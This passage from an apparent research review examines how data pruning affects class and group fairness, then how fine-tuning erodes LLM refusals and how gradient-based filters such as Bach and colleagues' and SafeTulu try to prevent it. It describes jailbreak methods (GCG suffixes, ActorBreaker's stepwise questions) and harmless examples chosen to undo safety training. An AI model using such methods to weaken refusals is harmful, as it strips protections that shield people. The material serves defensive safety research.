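An earlier paper came to a more favourable conclusion. According to Vysogorets and colleagues, Pote, Adnan and colleagues (2023), in *Classification Bias on a Data Diet*, found that the weakest classes became more accurate when they used EL2N to delete 10% to 20% of the data. Vysogorets and colleagues present their own findings as contradicting this, but their figures for worst-class accuracy suggest that both papers are right about different amounts of pruning:

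| Data kept | Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 84.8% | 35.8% | 17.8% |
| 80% | Random | 82.2% | 33.0% | 17.3% |
| 80% | GraNd | 85.1% | 39.0% | 15.8% |
| 80% | Forgetting | 85.0% | 33.3% | 15.2% |
| 30% | Random | 75.5% | 24.7% | 8.7% |
| 30% | GraNd | 77.0% | 12.3% | 1.0% |
| 30% | Forgetting | 79.1% | 26.3% | 1.0% |

Deleting a fifth of CIFAR-100 with GraNd, which EL2N approximates, raised worst-class accuracy by about three points, but deleting 70% reduced it by two-thirds. The benefit of light pruning is plausible because GraNd deletes the easiest examples first, and these come mostly from classes the model already handles well. On TinyImageNet, however, light pruning lowered worst-class accuracy.

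Small differences in worst-class accuracy mean little. Vysogorets and colleagues set aside half of each test set for other purposes, which leaves about 50 test images per class in CIFAR-100 and 25 in TinyImageNet. In TinyImageNet, a single image changes a class's accuracy by four percentage points. Averaging over three training runs reduces the noise from training but not the noise from so few test images.

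### Why deleting the right number is not enough

Vysogorets and colleagues use a small mathematical model to work out how much of each class a developer should keep. Each example is a single number x. In the easy class, x is normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In the hard class, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. The classes are equally common. The classifier picks a threshold t and assigns anything above it to the hard class. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the error rates are:

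easy class: Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

hard class: Φ((t − 1) / 1)

Average error is lowest, at 8.5%, with a threshold of −0.17, where the two distribution curves cross. This threshold misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. Worst-class error is lowest when the two classes have equal error rates, which happens at a threshold of −0.33. Both rates are then 9.1%, so the average error rises only to 9.1%.

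Ordinary training minimises average error, so it will find the fairer threshold only if that threshold gives the lowest average error on the training data. That threshold, −0.33, is 1.33 standard deviations from the mean of each class. The easy class's curve is twice as high there because it is half as wide. If the developer keeps half as many easy examples as hard ones, the curves cross there. To keep half the data overall, the developer should keep one third of the easy class and two thirds of the hard class, chosen at random within each.

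The random choice matters as much as the proportions. Vysogorets and colleagues also consider a pruning method that deletes the examples closest to the average of their class, since these are the most typical. In this model, a developer using it to delete half the data would keep 36% of the easy class and 64% of the hard class, close to the ideal proportions. But all the deleted examples are far from the threshold, and the two curves still cross at −0.17. The error rates don't change at all. The table gives the results of each method, calculated from the paper's formulas:

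| How half the data are chosen | Easy kept | Hard kept | Easy error | Hard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 100% | 100% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Delete the most typical examples | 36% | 64% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Same proportions, random choice | 36% | 64% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| Ideal proportions, random choice | 33% | 67% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Proportions set by error rates, random choice | 29% | 71% | 11.1% | 8.2% |

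The last row shows the rule that Vysogorets and colleagues use in practice, which substitutes a class's error rate for its spread because spread is hard to measure inside a neural network. In this example the substitution overcorrects, so the easy class ends up with the higher error, and worst-class error falls only from 12.1% to 11.1%.

The gain for the hard class comes entirely from moving the threshold. The model assigns more of the doubtful cases to the hard class without learning anything new about it, and this causes extra errors on the easy class.

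### The DRoP quotas

The method, DRoP (short for distributionally robust pruning), sets a quota for each class:

1. Train a preliminary model on all the data. About ten epochs are enough.
2. Measure the model's error rate on each class, using images it was not trained on.
3. Keep a share of each class proportional to its error rate, scaled so that the total comes to the intended size.
4. If a class's share comes to more than 100%, keep the whole class and divide the excess among the others, again in proportion to their error rates.
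5. Delete examples at random within each class until it meets its quota.

Suppose three classes of equal size have error rates of 5%, 15% and 70%, and the developer wants to keep half the data. The average error rate is 30%, so the first calculation keeps 8.3%, 25% and 116.7% of the classes. The third class can't exceed 100%, so the first two divide its excess 16.7 points in a ratio of one to three. The final shares are 12.5%, 37.5% and 100%.

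The table compares this with deleting half of the data at random.

| Dataset | Measure | All data | Random half | Half with DRoP quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy | 92.8% | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst class | 84.8% | 80.1% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy | 70.0% | 64.8% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst class | 35.8% | 30.1% | 45.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Average accuracy | 61.6% | 53.6% | 51.3% |
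| TinyImageNet | Worst class | 17.8% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

On CIFAR-100, pruning with quotas lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points compared with training on all the data. Most of that drop came from halving the number of images, since random deletion alone lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. The quotas lowered it by another 1.1 points but raised worst-class accuracy 15 points above random deletion, which was also higher than with the full dataset. The doubling on TinyImageNet amounts to only two or three test images.

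Deleting data with quotas also raised worst-class accuracy more than reweighting, the kind of fix OpenAI used for DALL·E 2. Vysogorets and colleagues tried a reweighting method that keeps all of CIFAR-100 and multiplies each class's loss by its current error rate. It raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points, compared with 9.5 for the quotas. A developer with more computing power could also train a larger network. One with six times as many parameters, trained on all of CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way, had a worst-class accuracy almost 10 points higher than the smaller network, and the quotas improved the larger network too.

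Quotas are much less reliable when the examples within each class are chosen by a difficulty score rather than at random. Across the nine combinations of dataset and density that Vysogorets and colleagues tabulate, adding quotas raised worst-class accuracy in eight with random choice, but lowered it in four with GraNd. Random deletion in the same class proportions as GraNd or forgetting counts often worked better for weak classes than deletion by those scores. The mathematical model predicts this, since deletion by score can remove the right number of examples from each class but the wrong ones.

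### How pruning removed almost every sexist post

The clearest case in text is *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024), in which Bandyopadhyay, Alonso-Moral and colleagues pruned a training set of 23,541 social media posts, 4,676 (20%) of them labelled sexist. They scored the posts with EL2N and two other measures, deleted 5% to 60% of them from the easy or the hard end, and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on the rest to detect sexism.

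Random deletion of up to half the posts made no significant difference to performance. But when they deleted the easiest 20% according to a score called PVI, almost all the sexist posts disappeared. The score measures how many bits of information the text gives the model about the label:

PVI = log₂ (probability of the correct label given the text) − log₂ (probability of the correct label without the text)

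The formula explains much of the result. A model that can't see the text does best by predicting the overall proportions, about 20% sexist and 80% not. If seeing the text raises the probability of the correct label to 1, the score is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, for a sexist post and log₂(1/0.8), or 0.3 bits, for any other. A sexist post therefore counts as easier than every non-sexist post once the model gives its correct label a probability of about 25%. Sexist posts made up nearly a fifth of the data, so deleting the easiest fifth removed little else. The same would happen to any rare class that a model recognises moderately well.

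Pruning by EL2N also removed sexist posts, but from the opposite end of the difficulty ranking. When Bandyopadhyay and colleagues deleted more than the hardest 25% of posts, they lost most of the sexist ones. A model that sees four non-sexist posts for every sexist one leans towards the common label, so it makes larger errors on sexist posts. The five posts with the highest EL2N scores were all labelled sexist, and the five with the lowest were all labelled non-sexist. Deleting the posts that EL2N rated easiest did not worsen the imbalance.

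Some of the hard posts may have the wrong label. One of the five posts insults a male politician with a vulgar word for female genitals, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is sexist. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues say that either the labels contain many errors or the datasets lack good examples near the boundary between classes. Either way, a developer who deletes the hardest quarter of the posts to clean up the labels can leave a sexism detector with almost no sexist posts to train on.

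### Groups within classes

Pruning can also remove a group within a class while leaving enough examples of the class as a whole. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, using ten datasets that each contain a misleading pattern. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a model can do well on average by relying on the background. Such a model fails on images of waterbirds on land, and the training set contains only 56 of them.

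Two of the datasets contain text. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or neutral, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions a gender, race, religion or sexual minority. In MultiNLI, the model judges how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue that the sentences contradict each other.

Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the classes as balanced as the data allowed, so that any effect would come from the groups within each class. The table shows worst-group accuracy on five of the datasets when the researchers kept 40% of the data, chosen at random or by EL2N.

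| Dataset | Random | Hardest 40% | Middle 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 50.5% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 66.5% | 58.6% |
| CelebA (hair colour, men and women) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 63.9% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 61.8% | 46.0% |

Keeping the easiest examples was worse for the weakest group than keeping a random selection in nine of the ten datasets, all except CelebA. Keeping examples of medium difficulty was worse in eight. Keeping the hardest was better in six, equal in one and worse in three, including both text datasets. The pattern across the ten datasets is stronger evidence than any single result, because single results are noisy. For example, the weakest group in CelebA scored 71.1% with a group-balanced 40% of the data and 56.7%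 with a group-balanced 60%.

Selecting training examples by EL2N hurt accuracy on text that mentions minorities. On CivilComments, it lowered worst-group accuracy by at least 13 points, whether Dharmasiri and colleagues kept hard, middling or easy comments. A score that doesn't depend on the model's errors, but measures how far an example lies from the nearest cluster of similar examples, did much better. Keeping examples with the highest, lowest or evenly spread scores left worst-group accuracy slightly above that of random selection, though keeping those with middle scores lowered it by about seven points.

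Average accuracy can hide these losses too. With only 10% of Waterbirds, average accuracy was 94.8% using the easiest examples and 95.3% using a random sample, but worst-group accuracy was 24.8% and 44.7%, respectively. Equalizing group sizes did not fully solve the problem. When Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest gave worst-group accuracy no higher than choosing at random, much as Vysogorets and colleagues found for classes.

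Pruning can also reduce bias if the developer selects examples for that purpose. In *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, Zayed and colleagues (2023) started with counterfactual augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training sentences, for example with "he" changed to "she". They found that some examples in the enlarged dataset did not improve fairness or even reduced it. On three text classification datasets, they pruned both originals and copies and got fairer results than by training on the whole augmented set, with at most half the examples. Vysogorets and colleagues describe the method as a modification of EL2N for groups defined by two attributes, such as male and female. The method requires sentences that a developer can convert from one group to the other, which is easy for pronouns but much harder for a dialect.

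### What carries over to safety filters

Developers who prune data to save computation usually delete easy examples first, because the model has already learned what they teach, while those who want to keep a fine-tuned model safe often delete examples with high loss or large gradients, because these change the model most. In the earlier two-group example, deleting the 17.6% of examples with the highest losses cut the share of group B, which has the higher average loss, from 5% to 3.0%. Deleting the same number of examples with the lowest losses would raise that share to 5.9%.

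The same reversal could happen with real language data. Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, scored requests to a Japanese voice assistant by how much their gradients varied during training. Scores tended to be higher in small domains, such as health and fitness, than in large ones, such as home automation, and higher in domains with more varied requests. Anand and colleagues were more likely to keep requests with high scores, and deleted about half of the data without a statistically significant increase in errors for users. A safety filter that deleted high-scoring requests would remove proportionally more data from the small and varied domains.

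Gradient-based safety filters, particularly those that keep only examples with moderate gradients, are closer to pruning that keeps easy or middling examples than to light EL2N pruning. Keeping easy or middling examples has mostly bad results for the weakest group, so the benefits of light EL2N pruning are not good evidence that these filters are fair. Even this comparison is loose, because the experiments used classifiers and the safety filters are for models that generate text.

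Classes also differ from social groups, so experiments on classes may exaggerate how much filtering would hurt a model's performance on a dialect. If a developer deletes a whole class, the model never learns to predict it, whereas a model trained without any African American English can still learn most of the same vocabulary from other English. But every example in a classification dataset is labeled with its class, so developers can count the missing examples and set quotas, which is much harder for dialects in web text.

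DRoP would be hard to adapt to a safety filter. Its quotas keep the most data from the classes with the highest error rates, even if wrong labels or planted examples caused the errors. It also works best when it deletes at random within each class, which leaves the proportion of harmful examples in that class unchanged. A safety filter has to choose which examples to delete. It could do so within a fixed quota for each group, but the GraNd results suggest that quotas alone would not reliably protect the weakest groups.

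## Dropping high-gradient examples to keep a fine-tuned model safe

Bach and colleagues delete the examples with the largest gradient norms, the quantity behind GraNd, to keep a model refusing harmful requests while a developer fine-tunes it on a series of new tasks. They also examine which examples have large gradients and conclude that their filter raises no fairness concern, but the data they examine could not reveal most of the ways the filter might be unfair.

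### Safety drift from harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured safety drift in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by fine-tuning two chat models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5.

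| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the drift worse, and a tiny dataset is enough to cause it under aggressive settings. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples for five epochs. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it answered instead of refusing, rose from 6% to 75%. But the model could still recognise such requests, since brief further training on ten safety examples brought the rate down to 0%.

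Fine-tuning on some harmless examples weakens a model's safety more than fine-tuning on others. In an experiment that Reddy and colleagues describe, 100 harmless examples chosen for the direction of their gradients raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. Guo and colleagues found that leaving out the worst examples reduces the loss of safety but doesn't prevent it. When they chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the attack success rate still reached 53%, compared with 76% for a random 100.

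### How the filter selects examples

Bach and colleagues' filter works on one batch of training examples at a time:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Discard examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation above or below the batch's mean. About 68% remain.
3. Compute the gradient norm of each remaining example and find the median.
4. Train on the examples with norms closest to the median, up to a fifth of the original batch.

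Suppose ten examples have losses of 0.6, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 3.0 and 6.4. The mean is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the filter discards the examples with losses of 0.6 and 6.4, which are more than one standard deviation from the mean. If the other eight have gradient norms of 1.5, 2.2, 3.1, 3.8, 4.0, 4.9, 7.0 and 12.0, the median is 3.9, and the model trains only on the two examples closest to it, with norms of 3.8 and 4.0.

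Bach and colleagues describe the method as filtering out high-gradient examples, but it removes four-fifths of the data, from both ends of the range. They exclude examples with very low loss because the model has probably already memorised them, and examples with small gradients because the model learns little from them.

### Results on four tasks in sequence

Bach and colleagues tested the filter on Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in turn: Dolly, GSM8K (school mathematics), MedMCQA (multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams) and SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension). They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. To measure safety, they gave the models 520 harmful requests and had a safety classifier judge the replies. The table shows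 attack success rates, averaged over the four stages and three training runs.

| Method | Qwen2.5 | LLaMA-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradients nearest the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

O-LoRA keeps all the data but makes each task's updates point in directions unrelated to those of earlier tasks. In the last row, Bach and colleagues kept the fifth of examples with the smallest gradients. This was the safest option, but average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with the middle fifth, so they recommend the middle fifth.

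The rates vary a lot between stages. On LLaMA-3.1 the standard deviation was 17 points for the filter and 28 for O-LoRA, so the filter's lead over O-LoRA could be chance. Its lead over ordinary fine-tuning is less likely to be chance because it recurred in other tests. On HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, LLaMA-3.1 answered 5.0% of harmful requests with the filter, 17.2% with random selection and 27.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. When Alpaca replaced Dolly as the first dataset, the rate on Qwen2.5 was 10.4% with the filter and 39.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

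### Better examples or just fewer of them

Training on less data could also reduce drift, so the filter needs to beat a random sample of the same size. In a preliminary experiment on Dolly alone, Bach and colleagues made that comparison, using 3,000 examples each time:

| Examples used | Qwen2.5 | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients nearest the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
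| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

These attack success rates show that the choice of examples matters as well as their number. But for the main experiment, Bach and colleagues describe the baseline only as "random sampling" and do not say how many examples it kept. The number could make a big difference. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca examples with LoRA, they measured an attack success rate of 2% after 100 examples and 45% after 5,000. If the random baseline kept more than a fifth of the data, part of the 21-point gap on Qwen2.5 comes from quantity.

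Another result suggests that the safety benefit doesn't come only from training on less data. When Bach and colleagues kept three-fifths of each batch on Qwen3 instead of one-fifth, the attack success rate rose only from 6.0% to 6.6%, still well below the 11.8% for random selection. The loss filter leaves only about 68% of a batch, so the gradient step removed just another 8% of the batch. On this model, most of the safety benefit seems to come from removing the most extreme examples. A developer could keep three times as much data, and probably more of any small group's examples, with little or no loss of safety. This result needs to be repeated on the other two models.

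### Clipping large gradients instead

Gradient clipping keeps every training example but scales down any update that exceeds a set size. Ordinary fine-tuning in these experiments already used a limit of 1.0, and the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 was 36.7%. Lowering the limit to 0.5 reduced the rate only to 31.2%, and a limit of 0.1 gave 32.4%, compared with 10.2% for the filter. Bach and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety depends on which examples produce large gradients, not on the size of the updates.

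The comparison is weak because developers normally clip the average gradient of a batch, so one example with a very large gradient still largely determines the direction of the update. AdamW, the training algorithm used here, also divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient size. As a result, once the clipping limit is low enough to shrink nearly every batch's gradient to the same length, lowering it further changes very little.

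A fairer test would clip each example's gradient before averaging. Rare examples would then still influence the model, though less than in ordinary training. The filter already computes gradients one example at a time, so clipping would add little computation.

### Why large gradients might weaken refusals

Bach and colleagues explain their results with a theory that Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model sees far more text in pretraining than in safety training, so further training tends to pull it back towards its pretrained state, before it learned to refuse. Gradients are largest where the model's predictions differ most from the answers in the new data. Bach and colleagues suggest that these are often places where safety training had changed the model, so learning the new answers undoes the change.

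The main evidence comes from KL divergence, which measures how much two models' predictions differ. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Qwen2.5 was further from the original safe model than after training on the middle group (0.25 against 0.17) and closer to the pretrained one (0.14 against 0.18). LLaMA-3.1 showed the same pattern. This fits the theory, but the high-gradient examples also have unusually short answers. Learning to give short answers could make a model resemble its pretrained version for reasons unrelated to refusals.

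They also compared the gradients of 500 Dolly examples with the direction from the safe model to the pretrained one:

r = θ(pretrained) − θ(safe)

In one part of Qwen2.5's last layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.119 for high-gradient examples and 0.104 for moderate ones. The corresponding averages for LLaMA-3.1 were 0.104 and 0.102. Bach and colleagues call this preliminary support. But a training step moves the parameters against the gradient, so a positive similarity with r means that training on the example moves the model away from its pretrained state. Either the published formula lacks a minus sign or the result contradicts the theory.

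A simpler explanation may be that short answers weaken refusals by putting more of the training loss on the first few tokens of a reply, which determine whether the model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes these tokens. Making a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. Fine-tuning usually averages the loss over the tokens of the answer, so the first token supplies about a tenth of the loss in an 11-token answer and a two-hundredth in a 200-token answer.

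Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a result in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that neither account predicts. They sorted Dolly examples by answer length and trained Qwen3-8B on groups of 1,000. The group with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, had the lowest attack success rate, at 1.8%. They also showed that such answers have a high loss because the first token and the early ending are hard to predict, and there are few other tokens to bring the average down. They conclude that unadjusted gradients exaggerate the risk of short answers. The attack success rate may also be low because a model trained on three-token answers generates too little text to be harmful.

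*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage instead. Bach and colleagues' experiments are reasonable evidence that high-gradient Dolly examples cause more drift than others. But the reason is still unknown, so a developer can't assume that gradient norms will pick out the harmful examples in a different dataset. If they don't, the filter deletes unusual data without making the model safer.

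### The fairness audit

To find out what their filter removes, Bach and colleagues computed gradients for 10,000 Dolly examples with Qwen2.5 and divided the examples into three groups:

| | Small gradients | Moderate gradients | Large gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient norm | 1.35 | 3.89 | 16.77 |
| Average loss | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5.23 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 201.7 | 54.6 | 11.5 |

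Of the examples with large gradients, 28.6% were classification tasks and 15.2% were closed questions, which the model answers from a supplied passage. Bach and colleagues infer that the gradients are large because the model tends to write long answers but the data contain short ones. They say this indicates "no fairness concern", because the filter responds to the format of an answer rather than to its content or to demographics.

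The audit shows that gradient norm is closely related to answer length in Dolly. Classification tasks were also about twice as common in the high-gradient group as in the whole dataset, where they make up 13.3%. But the two task types together account for only 44% of the group, and Bach and colleagues do not say what the rest were. The audit also does not cover everything the filter deletes, since the filter drops most of the long answers with small gradients too.

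These results don't show how the filter treats dialects, languages or groups of people, because the examples had no labels for any of them. Dolly is also poorly suited to testing this, because it is an English dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks and probably contains very little dialect. Even if 1% of the examples were in a dialect and the filter removed all of them, the average length of the removed answers would barely change, so the published averages would not reveal the problem. A filter can respond to both length and dialect, so evidence that it responds to length doesn't rule out an effect on dialect.

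Existing measurements give some idea of how large a dialect effect might be. Yang found that loss was 0.56 higher on average for African American English. Suppose that answers in standard English have losses with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and that a few answers in the dialect have losses 0.56 higher:

| Removed by the loss filter | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss too low | 16% | 6% |
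| Loss too high | 16% | 33% |
| Total | 32% | 39% |

The filter removes twice as large a share of the dialect as of other English for high loss, but a smaller share for low loss, which offsets much of the difference. Overall, it removes the dialect at 1.2 times the rate of other English, compared with 6.8 times for C4's blocklist. The gradient step that follows could widen or narrow the gap.

The effect also depends on whether the dialect appears in the question or the answer. The loss is usually computed only on the answer, so a question in African American English with an answer in standard English might pass the filter as easily as any other example. The risk is greater for people who want a model to reply in their own dialect, because the training answers then have to be in that dialect too.

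The audit points to a different problem, with the coverage of tasks. If a developer mixes long explanations with short labels, such as "urgent" or "routine" for messages to a clinic, the filter will tend to delete the labels. This doesn't happen when all the answers are short, because the median is then lower too and the filter can't single them out.

### The cost to new tasks

Deleting the examples that would change a model most might also stop it from learning. Bach and colleagues' results by task make it possible to check this. The table shows accuracy on each task immediately after the model trained on it.

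| Task | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 | 67.1% | 64.4% | 68.6% |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1 | 23.4% | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5 | 61.1% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1 | 60.1% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Medicine | Qwen3 | 59.4% | 58.3% | 55.1% |
| Reading | Qwen2.5 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 65.4% |
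| Reading | LLaMA-3.1 | 70.4% | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Qwen3 | 52.9% | 55.4% | 59.0% |

Only in medicine did the filter consistently do worse than random selection. The gaps of 1.6 to 3.2 points matter because the models already knew a good deal of medicine and had little to gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the medical questions raised Qwen3's accuracy by 3.9 points, random selection raised it by 3.1, and the filter raised it by 0.4. LLaMA-3.1 gained 1.1 and 1.3 points with the first two methods and lost 0.8 with the filter, though that loss is well within the variation between runs. If the random baseline used more data, that could explain part of these differences too.

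The form of the medical questions may also have contributed. If the model has to produce only the letter of the correct option, its loss is 0.1 when it gives that letter a probability of 0.9, and 3.0 when it gives it a probability of 0.05. The filter then discards the questions that the model gets most confidently wrong, which are often the ones it most needs to learn from. This can't be the full explanation, because reading comprehension also has short answers and two of the three models did better on it with the filter.

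The average scores obscure the medical result because they include earlier tasks, which the filter helps models remember. After medical training with the filter, Qwen3 still solved 67.4% of the mathematics problems, compared with 44.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Changing a model less reduces forgetting but may also reduce learning, which is a bad tradeoff for a developer who is fine-tuning a model because it works badly in some language or speciality.

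Several methods reduce drift without deleting data. Attack success rates with O-LoRA were within about six points of the filter's, and models trained with it learned medicine about as well as they did with ordinary fine-tuning. However, Qwen2.5 scored 40.4% on mathematics after training with O-LoRA, compared with 65.4% with the filter. *DataShield* (2026) surveys other defences, which freeze the parameters that matter most for safety during fine-tuning or repair them afterwards.

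Developers can also mix examples of safe behaviour into the new data. Bach and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting such examples, but a developer may not need many. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that carefully chosen safety examples, amounting to 0.05% of the training data, reduced harmful output by up to 41%. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. But when Qi and colleagues added between 250 and 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca in 2023, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the highest harmfulness score fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning.

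### A paired-dialect test

Researchers could test whether the filter is fair to a dialect by giving it the same examples in two dialects. Some paired examples already exist. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems from seven benchmarks, including 150 from GSM8K. The speakers checked one another's versions for naturalness, and other people checked that no information had changed. Across the models tested, accuracy averaged 59.7% on the standard versions and 52.9% on the dialect versions. Accuracy fell less when the problems were rewritten by rule, so a test of the filter should use text written by speakers.

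The test could have four steps:

1. **Write the answers.** Lin and colleagues' speakers rewrote questions, but fine-tuning mostly depends on answers. Speakers would need to write those too, so that each problem has four versions, with the question and the answer each in either dialect.
2. **Run the filter.** Researchers would put each version in turn into the same batch of standard English examples and record whether the filter keeps it. The rest of the batch has to stay the same because the filter judges examples against the batch's mean and median.
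3. **Compare removal rates.** They would do this for each dialect overall and then for answers of similar length, to separate the effect of dialect from that of length.
4. **Train and test models.** They would fine-tune on a larger mixed set and measure accuracy in both dialects, along with the attack success rate for harmful requests in both.

The second and third steps require no training, so they would take little compute. A gap as large as the one calculated above, 32% against 39%, would be nearly four standard errors with 1,216 problems, but little more than one with only the 150 from GSM8K, which are too few to tell whether the gap is real.

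The fourth step compares models trained on three sets of equal size: the filter's selection, a random sample, and a random sample with the same share of dialect examples as the filter's selection. If the third model does worse in the dialect than the second, the cause is the dialect's smaller share, and a quota for each dialect should help. If the first does worse in the dialect than the third, the filter is keeping the wrong dialect examples, perhaps those closest to standard English. A quota would not fix that, but a looser filter or clipping each example's gradient might.

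## SafeTulu: removing examples whose gradients point towards unsafe answers

Whereas Bach and colleagues filter examples by how much each would change a model, Reddy and colleagues filter them by the direction of the change. In October 2026 they released SafeTulu, a version of the fine-tuning dataset Tulu 3 without the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned most closely with those of unsafe answers. They also published removal rates for each source in the dataset and compared the rates for some languages. English lost a larger share of its examples than other major languages did, contrary to what the earlier cases would suggest.

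### Scoring 939,343 examples

To a first approximation, a training step on one example affects an unsafe answer as follows:

fall in the unsafe answer's loss ≈ learning rate × (example's gradient · unsafe answer's gradient)

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this approximation to rank harmless examples by their likely effect on safety, comparing each one with both unsafe and safe answers.

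Such a ranking is expensive to compute for a large dataset, because a full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Reddy and colleagues made it cheap enough for all of Tulu 3:

1. Take 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public collection of safe and unsafe replies.
2. Compute gradients for these answers and for every training example, using a small model (Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters) and only the last four of its transformer blocks, the units stacked to form the network.
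3. Compress each layer's gradient. A random projection shrinks it to a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, and two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, then approximate the grid. This leaves 64 numbers per layer.
4. Sort the unsafe answers into clusters, and score each example by its average similarity to the answers in the cluster it matches best.
5. Delete the 20% of examples with the highest scores, about 188,000 in all.

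The similarity between an example and an unsafe answer is the sum of (u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂) over all the layers used. Computing the compressed gradients for the whole training set took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

The compressed gradients are a rough guide. Reddy and colleagues chose the number of blocks by testing how well the gradients predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. The gradients ranked a newly solved problem above another problem 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results also depend on the model that computes the gradients. One experiment tested whether insecure computer code had gradients closer to those of harmful replies than secure code did. The insecure example ranked higher 87% of the time in a Mistral model that had already become harmful through training on such code, but only 43% of the time in the same model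 before that training.

### Safer models with little loss of ability

Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the full dataset, on SafeTulu and on three other versions that each omitted 20% of the data. One omitted random examples, one omitted those that a language model judged least safe, and one omitted those chosen using He and colleagues' ranking. The researchers then attacked the models with GCG and ActorBreaker. GCG appends characters to a harmful request and adjusts them until the model is likely to comply. ActorBreaker approaches the harmful subject through a series of innocent-looking questions. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three training runs.

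| Model | Attack | All data | Random | Judge | He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | GCG | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | ActorBreaker | 43.0% | 41.7% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GCG | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ActorBreaker | 42.7% | 43.3% | 41.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 2 1B | GCG | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
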